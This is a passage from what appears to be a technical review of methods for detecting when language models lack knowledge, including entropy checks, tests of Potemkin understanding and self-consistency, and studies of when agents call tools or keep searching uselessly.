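The invitation cut persistent errors from 36 to 4 percent. But Kim and colleagues reclassified a question if the model expressed uncertainty on even one version of it, so the model may have answered most versions confidently. They also applied these labels only to questions that the model had first answered wrongly. An agent could treat any "I don't know" among its samples as a warning, but a developer would first have to measure how often the model also says this on questions it gets right.

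### Fluent inventions and refusals

Low entropy can have causes other than knowledge. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, studied the entropy of the next token as a model writes a single answer, not the spread of several answers. They asked four small models 100 questions that have answers and 100 that don't, such as ones about invented people or future events. This entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models, but it failed in two situations.

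The signal reversed for citations, and real citations had higher entropy than invented ones. A model can easily write something in the style of "Smith et al., 2024" because the format is so familiar, but reproducing a real citation requires specific details about which the model is less certain. A monitor that flags high entropy would therefore flag real citations rather than invented ones.

The other was refusals. Training teaches a model standard phrases for declining a question, and the model writes them with little uncertainty about the next token, so refusals have the same low entropy as confident right answers. As models learn to decline more of the questions they can't answer, low entropy becomes a less reliable sign of knowledge.

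The problem with refusals also affects semantic entropy. Ten replies of "I don't know" form one group, so their entropy is zero, the same as for ten matching answers. An agent has to identify refusals before it calculates the entropy, or it may treat an admission of ignorance as a sign of confidence.

Comparing several samples would expose an invented citation if the model produces the format with high confidence but names a different author each time. If it produces the same fictitious reference every time, neither token entropy nor semantic entropy helps. Mason and Anand describe the two measures as complementary, but they didn't test semantic entropy on these questions. They looked citations up instead. When a system could check 30 percent of its answers, using token entropy to choose them raised accuracy from 75.8 to 90.2 percent, and adding a citation lookup raised it to 91.8 percent.

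### How many extra answers a check needs

Farquhar and colleagues' method uses ten samples plus one low-temperature answer, which is the one the system would give. Grouping the samples takes another 18 to 90 short calls to a separate model, because there are nine pairs to compare if all ten agree and 45 if all ten differ, and each pair needs a judgment in both directions. The samples can run at the same time, so the delay needn't be ten times as long, but the cost of generating answers still rises about tenfold.

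Fewer samples are often enough. In Manakul and colleagues' test, reducing the number from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76. Small samples mainly miss rare disagreements. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, four samples will include both answers 34 percent of the time, ten samples 65 percent and twenty 88 percent. With a 70 to 30 split, four samples will include both 75 percent of the time. A handful of samples is therefore enough to find questions on which a model is close to guessing, but not to confirm that it is nearly always consistent.

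An agent that takes 50 steps and samples ten versions of each would generate 500 drafts, which is hard to justify when most of the steps are harmless. It makes more sense to run the check only on steps that are difficult to undo. Long drafts are also hard to group by meaning, because two versions of a program can differ in many ways that don't matter. An agent could instead compare only the details that would do damage if they were wrong, such as a package name, the path of a file to delete or a payment amount.

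### When a second model adds information

More samples from the same model can't expose an error that it makes every time, but an answer from a different model might. Manakul and colleagues used a second model to check sentences, but not to produce its own answer. With four samples, ChatGPT was slightly better than GPT-3 at judging whether GPT-3's passages supported a sentence, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.73. Scoring the sentences with LLaMA's token probabilities instead of GPT-3's gave much worse results, perhaps because LLaMA gives low probabilities to ordinary words that don't match its own style.

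Comparing two models' answers is more promising. The answers must differ whenever exactly one model is right, which happened on about 20 percent of the factual questions in Ashuach and colleagues' comparison of open-weight models. They may also differ when both models are wrong, so the check misses errors only when both give the same wrong answer.

How often a second model exposes the first model's errors depends on where those errors come from. If the first model has learned an unusual falsehood or confused two obscure people, a model with different training data may well answer differently, and that single answer could reveal an error that ten samples from the first model would not. Two models are more likely to share a common misconception, since both have probably read it many times. If both name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the second answer adds little evidence, and an agent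 would learn more by looking the capital up.

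## Tests for missing or incoherent concepts

Suppose an agent reviews a company's contracts and lists the ones that renew automatically, so that staff can cancel those they no longer want. If it misunderstands automatic renewal, it can leave dozens of contracts off the list, whereas a missing date would affect only one entry. Each wrong decision may look sound on its own, because the agent can quote the clause accurately and give a plausible reason for it.

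Researchers therefore have a model do several things with a concept, such as define it, recognise it and produce an example. They then compare the results with correct answers or with each other.

### Potemkin understanding

If someone correctly defines a haiku as a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, most people assume the person can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption holds because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes the middle line has eight syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

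They call such questions keystones. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that sorts pieces of text into valid and invalid uses, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which, given any interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, f*. (The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements.) If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing an exam designed for people doesn't establish that a model understands the subject.

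Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of each concept as the keystone. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three ways, and the table shows how often they failed after defining a concept correctly.

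| Task | Published rate | Plain error rate | Published range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generate: write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

The published classification rate is twice the error rate. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time, so after doubling, a rate of 1 means chance performance and 0 means no errors. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models made fewer errors when classifying than in the other tasks, even though the published classification rate is higher.

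The failure rate for generating examples also differed widely by subject. Averaged over the seven models, it was about 71 percent for game theory, 40 percent for literary techniques and 16 percent for psychological biases. A game theory task might require a table of payoffs in which every number is different and one player's best strategy is to choose the first action with a given probability. A model could understand the concept and still get the arithmetic wrong. About 80 percent of the edits came from game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

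For psychological biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three experts decided the right answer by majority vote. Classification was worst here, with published rates of 0.62 to 0.82, but whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion.

### The incoherence test

These failures could mean that a model has a stable but mistaken idea of a concept, or that its ideas conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. The score is

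incoherence = 2 × share of texts on which the judgment conflicts with what the model set out to write

Again, a score of 0 means full agreement and 1 means no better than random judgments. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, with an average of 0.22. This means o3-mini contradicted itself on 1 or 2 percent of its texts, GPT-4o on 32 percent and the average model on 11 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, about the same as guessing.

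A model with a low incoherence score can still have the concept wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 but misclassified about 27 percent of the researchers' examples. Qwen2-VL scored 0.06 in game theory but failed every generation task there for the concepts it had defined correctly. The extra conditions made those tasks harder, but an operator who saw only the score would have had no warning of the failures.

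### The automated "lower bound"

Mancoridis and colleagues also built a test that needs no expert labels beyond the answers to an existing exam:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU. If it is right, the test continues.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, so that a model can't do well by approving everything.
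4. In separate queries, it grades the answers. A disagreement occurs if it rejects an answer that it meant to be right or accepts one that it meant to be wrong.

The published rate is 0.62, twice the disagreement rate of 31 percent. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound because every disagreement involves at least one error, but some errors produce no disagreement, such as when the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

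However, the errors may not all come from misunderstood concepts. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then wrongly disagreed with this answer when grading it. A model may also fail to plant a convincing error, or grade too strictly, since the prompt told it to accept only answers whose reasoning was completely correct. The 31 percent is therefore a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but not on how often the model misunderstood a concept.

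The two automated tests also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest incoherence scores in the first test but two of the three lowest rates in the second. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low incoherence score in the first test but the highest rate in the second, 0.86. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, their rankings should be more alike.

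### Slips and the missing human baseline

Someone who understands a game theory concept can still misread a table of payoffs. Slips like this should occur irregularly, whereas a misconception should cause errors wherever a particular feature appears. Mancoridis and colleagues tested a stricter rule that credited a model with a concept only if it gave a correct definition and several correct classifications. Meeting this rule only modestly raised the chance that the model would get all ten further questions right. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that understood the concept perfectly but slipped on 5 percent of questions would miss at least one about 40 percent of the time.

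Slips and partly wrong rules are hard to separate even with many repetitions. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the open-weight models they tested, got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If a model either had a rule or lacked it, and never slipped, it would solve all ten grids about as often as it solved any single grid. The shortfall could come from rules that work on only some grids, but it could also come from slips, because a single wrong cell counts as a failure.

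The study of Potemkin understanding has no human baseline. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a serious problem for the claim that the models' errors are unlike human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they selected those examples to show this. The missing baseline matters less to someone deploying an agent, who mainly needs to know that a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it.

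The post also argues that doubling exaggerates the results, although it wrongly halves the generation and editing rates too. It notes that reasoning models contradict themselves less. DeepSeek-R1 had an incoherence score of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. But R1 failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 percent for V3.

### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

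The models in the 2025 study are now old, but Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a broader set of tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model named the concept behind a benchmark question, which produced 491 concepts. It then wrote something that depended on the concept and judged the result in a separate query. The scale is the reverse of the 2025 study's, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance.

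The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. If these were yes-or-no judgments, the scores correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as in 2025. The models and concepts were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the result gives little sign that the problem had gone away.

In one of the harder tests, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to answer it. Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within the margin of error of chance. The samples were small, and developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may not describe the best current systems.

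Asking a model the same question several times would probably miss many of these contradictions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves on this test, although models with additional training on a narrow task often did. The contradictions that Mancoridis and Hitzig found arose when a model switched from writing to judging, as an agent does when it writes a plan and then reviews it.

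Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the consistency scores with how often the models repeated physician-confirmed mistakes from a set of medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, so it doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone.

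### Training a model to agree with itself

Before the Potemkin study, researchers had already compared what a model produces with what it accepts. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT answering "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases in which the model's judgment matches what it produced. To stop a model from scoring 100 percent by approving everything, Li and colleagues randomly asked it for right or wrong answers, or made it choose between two options in random order.

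GPT-4's answers were consistent with its judgments of them 76 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Consistency reached 95 percent on trivia questions but only 62 percent on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to get a new total. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B, an open-weight model, on its own consistent pairs of answers and judgments, without telling it which answers were correct. Its consistency rose from 60 to over 90 percent, and both its answers and its judgments became more accurate on average.

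Consistency can also rise while accuracy falls. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure of consistency that covers every candidate answer, not just the one the model gives. It correlates the scores a model gives the candidates when producing an answer with the scores it gives them when judging whether they are correct. In one mismatch, a model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

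In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B was trained to rank answers in the same order whether it was generating or judging them. For questions about categories, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUROC of the model's judgments fell from 0.970 to 0.935. For synonyms, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but one measure of the model's accuracy at generating them fell from 78 to 51 percent. After such training, an agent's agreement with itself may be weaker evidence that it is right.

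### Checking the prerequisites

Another way to look for a faulty concept is to test the simpler ideas beneath it. Someone who can explain why one type of neural network trains faster than another should also know what an activation function is. Ko, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, broke 91 difficult questions in maths and science into 1,480 simpler ones and scored each answer from 1 to 5. They call it a backward discrepancy when a model does better on a hard question than on a simpler one beneath it:

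backward discrepancy = max(0, (average score on the harder questions − score on the simpler one) / 4)

The average discrepancy was 0.134 for Llama 2 7B and 0.044 for Llama 3 70B, so the larger, newer model had fewer or smaller gaps. In one case, Llama 3 70B recalled a complex formula correctly but couldn't apply it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the simpler questions and marked the answers, so some of the discrepancies may be marking errors.

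Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared eight models with more than 18,000 students on 4,118 maths questions. They used New York State's teaching standards to identify which questions were prerequisites for others. The table covers three of the models and the students. The last two columns count only the prerequisites of questions that the model or student answered correctly.

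| | Questions right | Prerequisites right | Right answers with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |

The last column is a strict measure, since a question has 16 prerequisites on average and one wrong answer is enough to fail. The third column is more informative. A student who got a question right was much more likely than usual to get its prerequisites right, but the three models' accuracy on those prerequisites barely differed from their overall accuracy. A model's success on a hard question was therefore almost useless for predicting whether it would get the simpler ones right. By the same logic, a failed prerequisite would be a weak sign that a model was about to get the hard question wrong.

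The comparison with students is imperfect because the students attempted only some of the questions. In addition, GPT-4.1 mini assigned the concepts to the questions, and a manual check of 400 found about a fifth were wrong. When Cui and colleagues used only the questions they had confirmed, the gap between the students and the best model in the last column stayed about the same (81.6 compared with 55.7 percent).

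When Cui and colleagues supplied missing background by putting solved prerequisite questions in the prompt, Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy rose by only 0.5 percentage points. Solved questions that resembled the target question helped more.

### Self-Familiarity

Most of these tests compare finished answers. Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, designed a check called Self-Familiarity that runs before the model responds to a request:

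1. Extract the concepts from the request, join fragments that belong together and drop common words such as "year".
2. Ask the model to explain each concept in a short paragraph.
3. Remove the concept's name from the explanation and ask the model what the text is about. The probability it gives to a reply containing the original name is the familiarity score.
4. Combine the scores. The rarest concept counts most, and each less rare one counts half as much as the one before.
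5. Withhold the response if the combined score is below a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set using 192 well-known concepts.

Suppose a request mentions an obscure drug with a score of 0.1 and a common disease with a score of 0.7. The combined score is (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.3. If the threshold is 0.5, the model withholds its response, and the drug's low score shows that it is the problem. In a case study, Vicuna-13B invented an explanation of Beyfortus, then a newly approved drug, and had great difficulty recovering the name from that explanation. It answered correctly after a search supplied background.

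Luo and colleagues tested the check on 515 requests about 180 concepts in fields such as medicine, law and music. It separated familiar from unfamiliar concepts with an AUROC of 0.918 to 0.927 in four small models. Asking the models whether they knew the concept gave an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.809. When people rather than GPT-4 judged which concepts Vicuna knew, the check's AUROC was 0.892.

These older results come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method needs control over how the model generates text, so Luo and colleagues couldn't test it on models available only through a company's service. They also invented 74 of the 180 concepts, so some of the method's success may come from recognising unfamiliar names.

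A high score also doesn't show that the explanation is true. If a model believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, it will still easily recover the word "haiku" from its explanation. A check like this might also lead a model to withhold an answer it could have given. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, couldn't name unilateralism from a definition but could pick it out of a list.

### A worked example

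Suppose the agent reviewing contracts correctly defines automatic renewal as an extension for another term without a new agreement. It then reads this clause: "This agreement continues for further terms of one year unless either party gives 60 days' written notice." It decides that this isn't automatic renewal, because either party can stop it. This is wrong because the contract continues if neither party gives notice.

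The operator runs the incoherence test on two imaginary versions of the agent. Both make this mistake, but only one contradicts itself.

| Step | Incoherent concept | Consistently wrong concept |
|---|---|---|
| Define automatic renewal | Correct | Correct |
| Classify the clause | Wrong | Wrong |
| Write an example | "The licence renews each year unless the customer cancels." | "The licence renews each year and nobody may cancel." |
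| Judge that example in a separate query | Not automatic renewal | Automatic renewal |
| Result of the test | Contradiction | No contradiction |

The first version of the test flags a problem but doesn't identify which response is wrong. The example was correct and the judgment was mistaken, so an agent that revised the example to match its judgment would make things worse.

In the second version, the test finds nothing. Semantic entropy would be zero if the agent misclassified the clause in every sample, and Self-Familiarity would probably give a high score because the explanation is correct. The operator might expose the mistake by breaking the concept into parts, asking whether the contract continues if nobody acts and whether anyone has to sign a new agreement. If the agent answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, the clause meets the agent's own definition of automatic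 renewal, which contradicts its classification.

If the agent gets those questions wrong too, the operator needs evidence from outside the model, such as clauses that a lawyer has already classified. The set must include renewals that a party can cancel, because the agent classifies renewals nobody can cancel correctly and would pass a test that contained only those.

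## How agents choose between memory and tools

At each step, an agent can continue from parametric knowledge (what the model can produce from its trained weights) or call a tool such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt, and the model calls one by writing text in a fixed format. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Since a tool call is text the model can generate, like "I don't know", the model can make or skip a call without assessing what it knows.

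If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, the agent should answer the first part from memory and look up the second. Looking up the capital would be tool overuse, which wastes time and money. Answering the weather question from memory would be tool underuse, which usually produces a wrong answer.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems that drafted an answer and called a tool only if the model seemed uncertain. Developers later trained models to decide for themselves whether to call a tool.

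### Which calls does a model need?

A strong model can do without a tool that a weaker one needs. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the need for tools separately for each of four small models. The researchers asked every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed unless all ten answers were right. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each model called the tool.

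| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | TruthfulQA, tool needed | TruthfulQA, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Most of the models called the tool somewhat more often when they needed it, but Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator less on the problems it couldn't reliably solve. The models made the wrong choice on 27 to 54 percent of the arithmetic problems and 31 to 42 percent of the factual questions. In seven of the eight cases, the model would have made fewer wrong choices by never calling a tool. That comparison counts a needless call as heavily as a missed call, although a missed call does more harm. The definition of need is also strict, since a model that was right nine times out of ten still counts as needing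 the tool.

A model may need help and still not benefit from a search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search, which it did for 32 percent of the subjects. Picking the better of its answers with and without searching for each subject, in hindsight, would have raised the score to 0.94. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44 percent of the poor or middling answers but made 32 percent of the good ones worse.

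Some of this is probably chance. A near-perfect score has little room to rise, so random variation will mostly lower it. Choosing between answers in hindsight also favors those that scored well by luck, so no real agent could reach 0.94. More importantly, some models hardly chose at all. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time, while Mistral Small 3.1 never did, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

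### KAware

An agent may also judge correctly that it needs no tool and then call one. To separate the judgment from the action, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, built a set of 1,076 tasks called KAware and a testing method called KAPRO. They ran 18 models on each task twice. The first time, the model only had to mark which of the listed tools were essential. The second time, it did the task, and they recorded which tools it called. They scored both runs with

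score = tools both chosen and needed / tools chosen or needed

If a task needs only a weather service and the agent also calls a search engine, it scores 1/2. If a task needs no tool, the agent scores 1 for choosing none and 0 otherwise. The joint score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the average score for judging and b is the average score for acting, so it is low if either average is low.

The table gives results for the 398 tasks labelled as needing no tool. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

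| Model | Judging | Acting | Joint score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 59 | 72.2 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 33 | 44.2 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 45 | 14 | 21.8 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 | 41 | 38.8 | 59 |
| Qwen3-max | 13 | 19 | 15.5 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | 8 | 45 | 13.7 | 90 |

GPT-5 correctly classified 94 percent of these tasks as needing no tool but managed without one in only 59 percent. GPT-5.5, a newer model, did worse on both measures but passed many more tasks. Qwen3-max passed 96 percent of the tasks, with a joint score of 15.5.

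On the 310 tasks in which every part needs a tool, all the models scored above 96 for judging whether tools were needed. However, a model can score this high by marking every tool as essential. Qwen3-235B evidently marked almost every tool that way, since it scored 99 on these tasks but 8 on the tasks that need no tool. It called exactly the right tools in only about 55 percent of the 310 tasks.

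The labels are open to question too. Li and colleagues counted a tool as necessary if it changes something outside the model, uses live or private data, does heavy computation, handles more data than fits in a prompt, or works with a format the model can't process. They counted any other tool as unnecessary for every model, so a tool that looks up old, public facts is unnecessary even for a model that doesn't know the fact. A call that KAware counts as overuse may therefore be a sensible check.

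The pass rates give some support to this. Seven models used no tools on more than 40 percent of the no-tool tasks, and six of them passed only 59 to 61 percent. Of the 11 models that called tools more often, ten passed 83 percent or more. The calls may have helped, but models as different as GPT-4o and GPT-5 passed almost the same share, which is odd and may point to the grading. GPT-4.1 graded the tasks and could see the tool calls, so it may have favoured answers that a tool had backed up. Comparing each model's pass rate with and without tools on the same tasks would settle the matter.

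### When2Tool

When2Tool, a benchmark that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, avoids this problem by checking what models can do alone. It has 18 simulated environments of three kinds:

- In some, the agent has to calculate, and the numbers range from 20 + 20 to products of numbers in the billions and beyond.
- Some ask for facts, ranging from the year of the first Moon landing to the year of an invented treaty.
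- In others, the agent has to follow a procedure, such as predicting what a short program prints.

Sun and colleagues ran six open-weight models without tools to check the difficulty levels. On average, the models solved 69 percent of the easy tasks, 54 percent of the medium ones and 16 percent of the hard ones. When the models had tools and no instruction to limit their use, they made calls freely. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

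The researchers then trained a probe on each model's hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. Based on the probe's prediction, the researchers started the agent's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" or one announcing a direct answer, then let the model continue. The table compares this method with simpler ones for Qwen3-4B, on the 2,250 tasks that don't involve a chain of dependent steps.

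| Method | Right answers | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 89.2% | 2,118 |
| Instruction to use tools sparingly | 70.7% | 484 |
| Instruction to reason about the need first | 83.4% | 1,024 |
| Probe, cut-off 0.3 | 90.4% | 1,707 |
| Probe, cut-off 0.5 | 88.5% | 1,309 |

Telling the model to save tool calls made it skip necessary ones as well as unnecessary ones. Reasoning first had a similar but milder effect. With the probe, the model made 38 percent fewer tool calls and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with the model's own answer to whether it could solve the task alone. At about 1,700 calls, this gave 87.1 percent correct answers, compared with 90.4 percent for the probe. The model's own report was therefore still useful, though somewhat less so than its hidden states.

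At a cut-off of 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 5. Reasoning first hurt both models badly. The smaller model fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it wrote that it would use a tool but never produced a valid call. Counting only the calls would make this look like poor judgment about when a tool was needed, but that judgment may have been sound.

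The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Some environments contain tasks that hardly any model could complete without a tool, such as computing the output of an unfamiliar hash function (a procedure that scrambles text into a fixed-length code). A probe could reach a high AUROC by recognising the type of task, without any information about the particular model. Probes trained on three of the five environments in each category still worked when the test included the other two, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues to difficulty. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only the task's text would help test for such cues.

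The signal was also weaker on ordinary factual questions. When Sun and colleagues applied Qwen3-4B's probe to six sets of search questions, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80. New probes trained on those sets scored 0.64 to 0.84. Yona and colleagues found about the same range for factual questions in general, so the figures above 0.9 are probably due in large part to the extreme tasks in the benchmark.

### Agents that keep querying a useless source

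After a search, the agent has to decide whether to search again. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this decision in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool they could break on purpose. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the supporting facts. When broken, the tool returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The agent had eight actions to search and answer.

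At each step, the researchers also copied the conversation and asked the agent, in the copy, whether the latest result was useful or useless. The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Most of them could also recognise good results, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered the question at most 7 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292 questions.

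Many of these agents could have answered from memory. After five useless results, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions. When it was forced to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether the agents lacked some piece of information, and supplied the candidates one at a time:

- Permission to answer from memory barely changed two of the three smallest models. The third, Qwen3-8B, began to stop early even when the tool was about to recover.
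- When the prompt stated the number of actions, the three smallest models mostly waited until the last one to answer. With the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls, with no gain in accuracy.
- Two of the four open-weight models partly followed a written rule to answer after five useless results. The other two answered early whatever they had judged.
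- Seeing a running count of their own "useless" judgments didn't make the three smallest models stop on that count.

The researchers then had the program remove every option except answering once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over six conditions in which the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one to three failures, or broke down partway.

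| Model | No help | Limit stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 33% | 21% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 31% | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 46% | 44% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 58% | 53% | 57% |

The enforced rule also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. Stating the limit did about as well on accuracy for some models, and better for Qwen2.5-7B. The rule's main advantage is that agents stopped at the same point whether they had 8 actions or 16. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly adjusted to the evidence without help, but it still used all its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

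The test may overstate the benefit of stopping, because it penalized a wrong answer no more than no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 60 percent of the questions it had to answer from memory, and a company might prefer a message that the search tool is down. The threshold of five also suits tools that recover after at most three failures, and a tool that recovers later would need a different threshold.

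A simple program that counted the words shared by the question and the result triggered the rule about as well as the agent did, so the rule did not depend on any special insight by the agent. When Zhang and colleagues made the useless results harder to spot by keeping them on topic, the agents still recognised most of them, and after five in a row they still answered no more than 23 percent of questions.

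### Training agents to search less

Some tool overuse comes from training. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer. By step 50, the agent searched on nearly every question. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. Searching often helps and the reward doesn't penalize it, so the agent learns to search by default. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also traces overuse to rewards of this kind.

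The obvious remedy is to deduct something for each search. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed deduction, the agent gave up necessary searches too, and training collapsed around step 250. They therefore made the deduction depend on what the agent could do at that stage of training:

1. For each question, the agent produces several answers with search switched off and several with it switched on.
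2. If at least two of the answers without search are right, the question doesn't need a search, and every search costs α points.
3. If none of the answers without search is right but some with search are, the question needs one. The cost is then α × max(0, N − M), where N is the number of searches in a run and M is the smallest number in any correct run.
4. All other questions carry no deduction.

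For example, if the shortest correct run used two searches, a correct run with five would lose 3α. The deduction applies only to fully correct answers, so the agent can't gain by skipping a search and getting the answer wrong. It starts only once the agent has learned to search well. Without this delay, average accuracy in the smaller of two models fell from 45.8 to 40.9 percent.

Repeating the first step throughout training matters because the agent's knowledge gaps change. In one training run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300. When Tang and colleagues set the labels before training and did not update them, accuracy was 42.8 percent.

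The models are Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Switching on the deduction cut the smaller model's searches from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, while its answer quality dipped slightly and then held steady. The table compares the finished agents with three others trained by reinforcement learning, with results averaged over seven question sets.

| Method | 3B: accuracy | 3B: searches per question | 7B: accuracy | 7B: searches per question |
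|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.1% | 0 | 29.1% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

On average, SAAS used fewer searches than any other search agent and had the best or second-best accuracy. Its one clear loss was on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where HiPRAG was more accurate by 8 to 9 percentage points at both model sizes, so some of the searches that SAAS avoided there would probably have helped.

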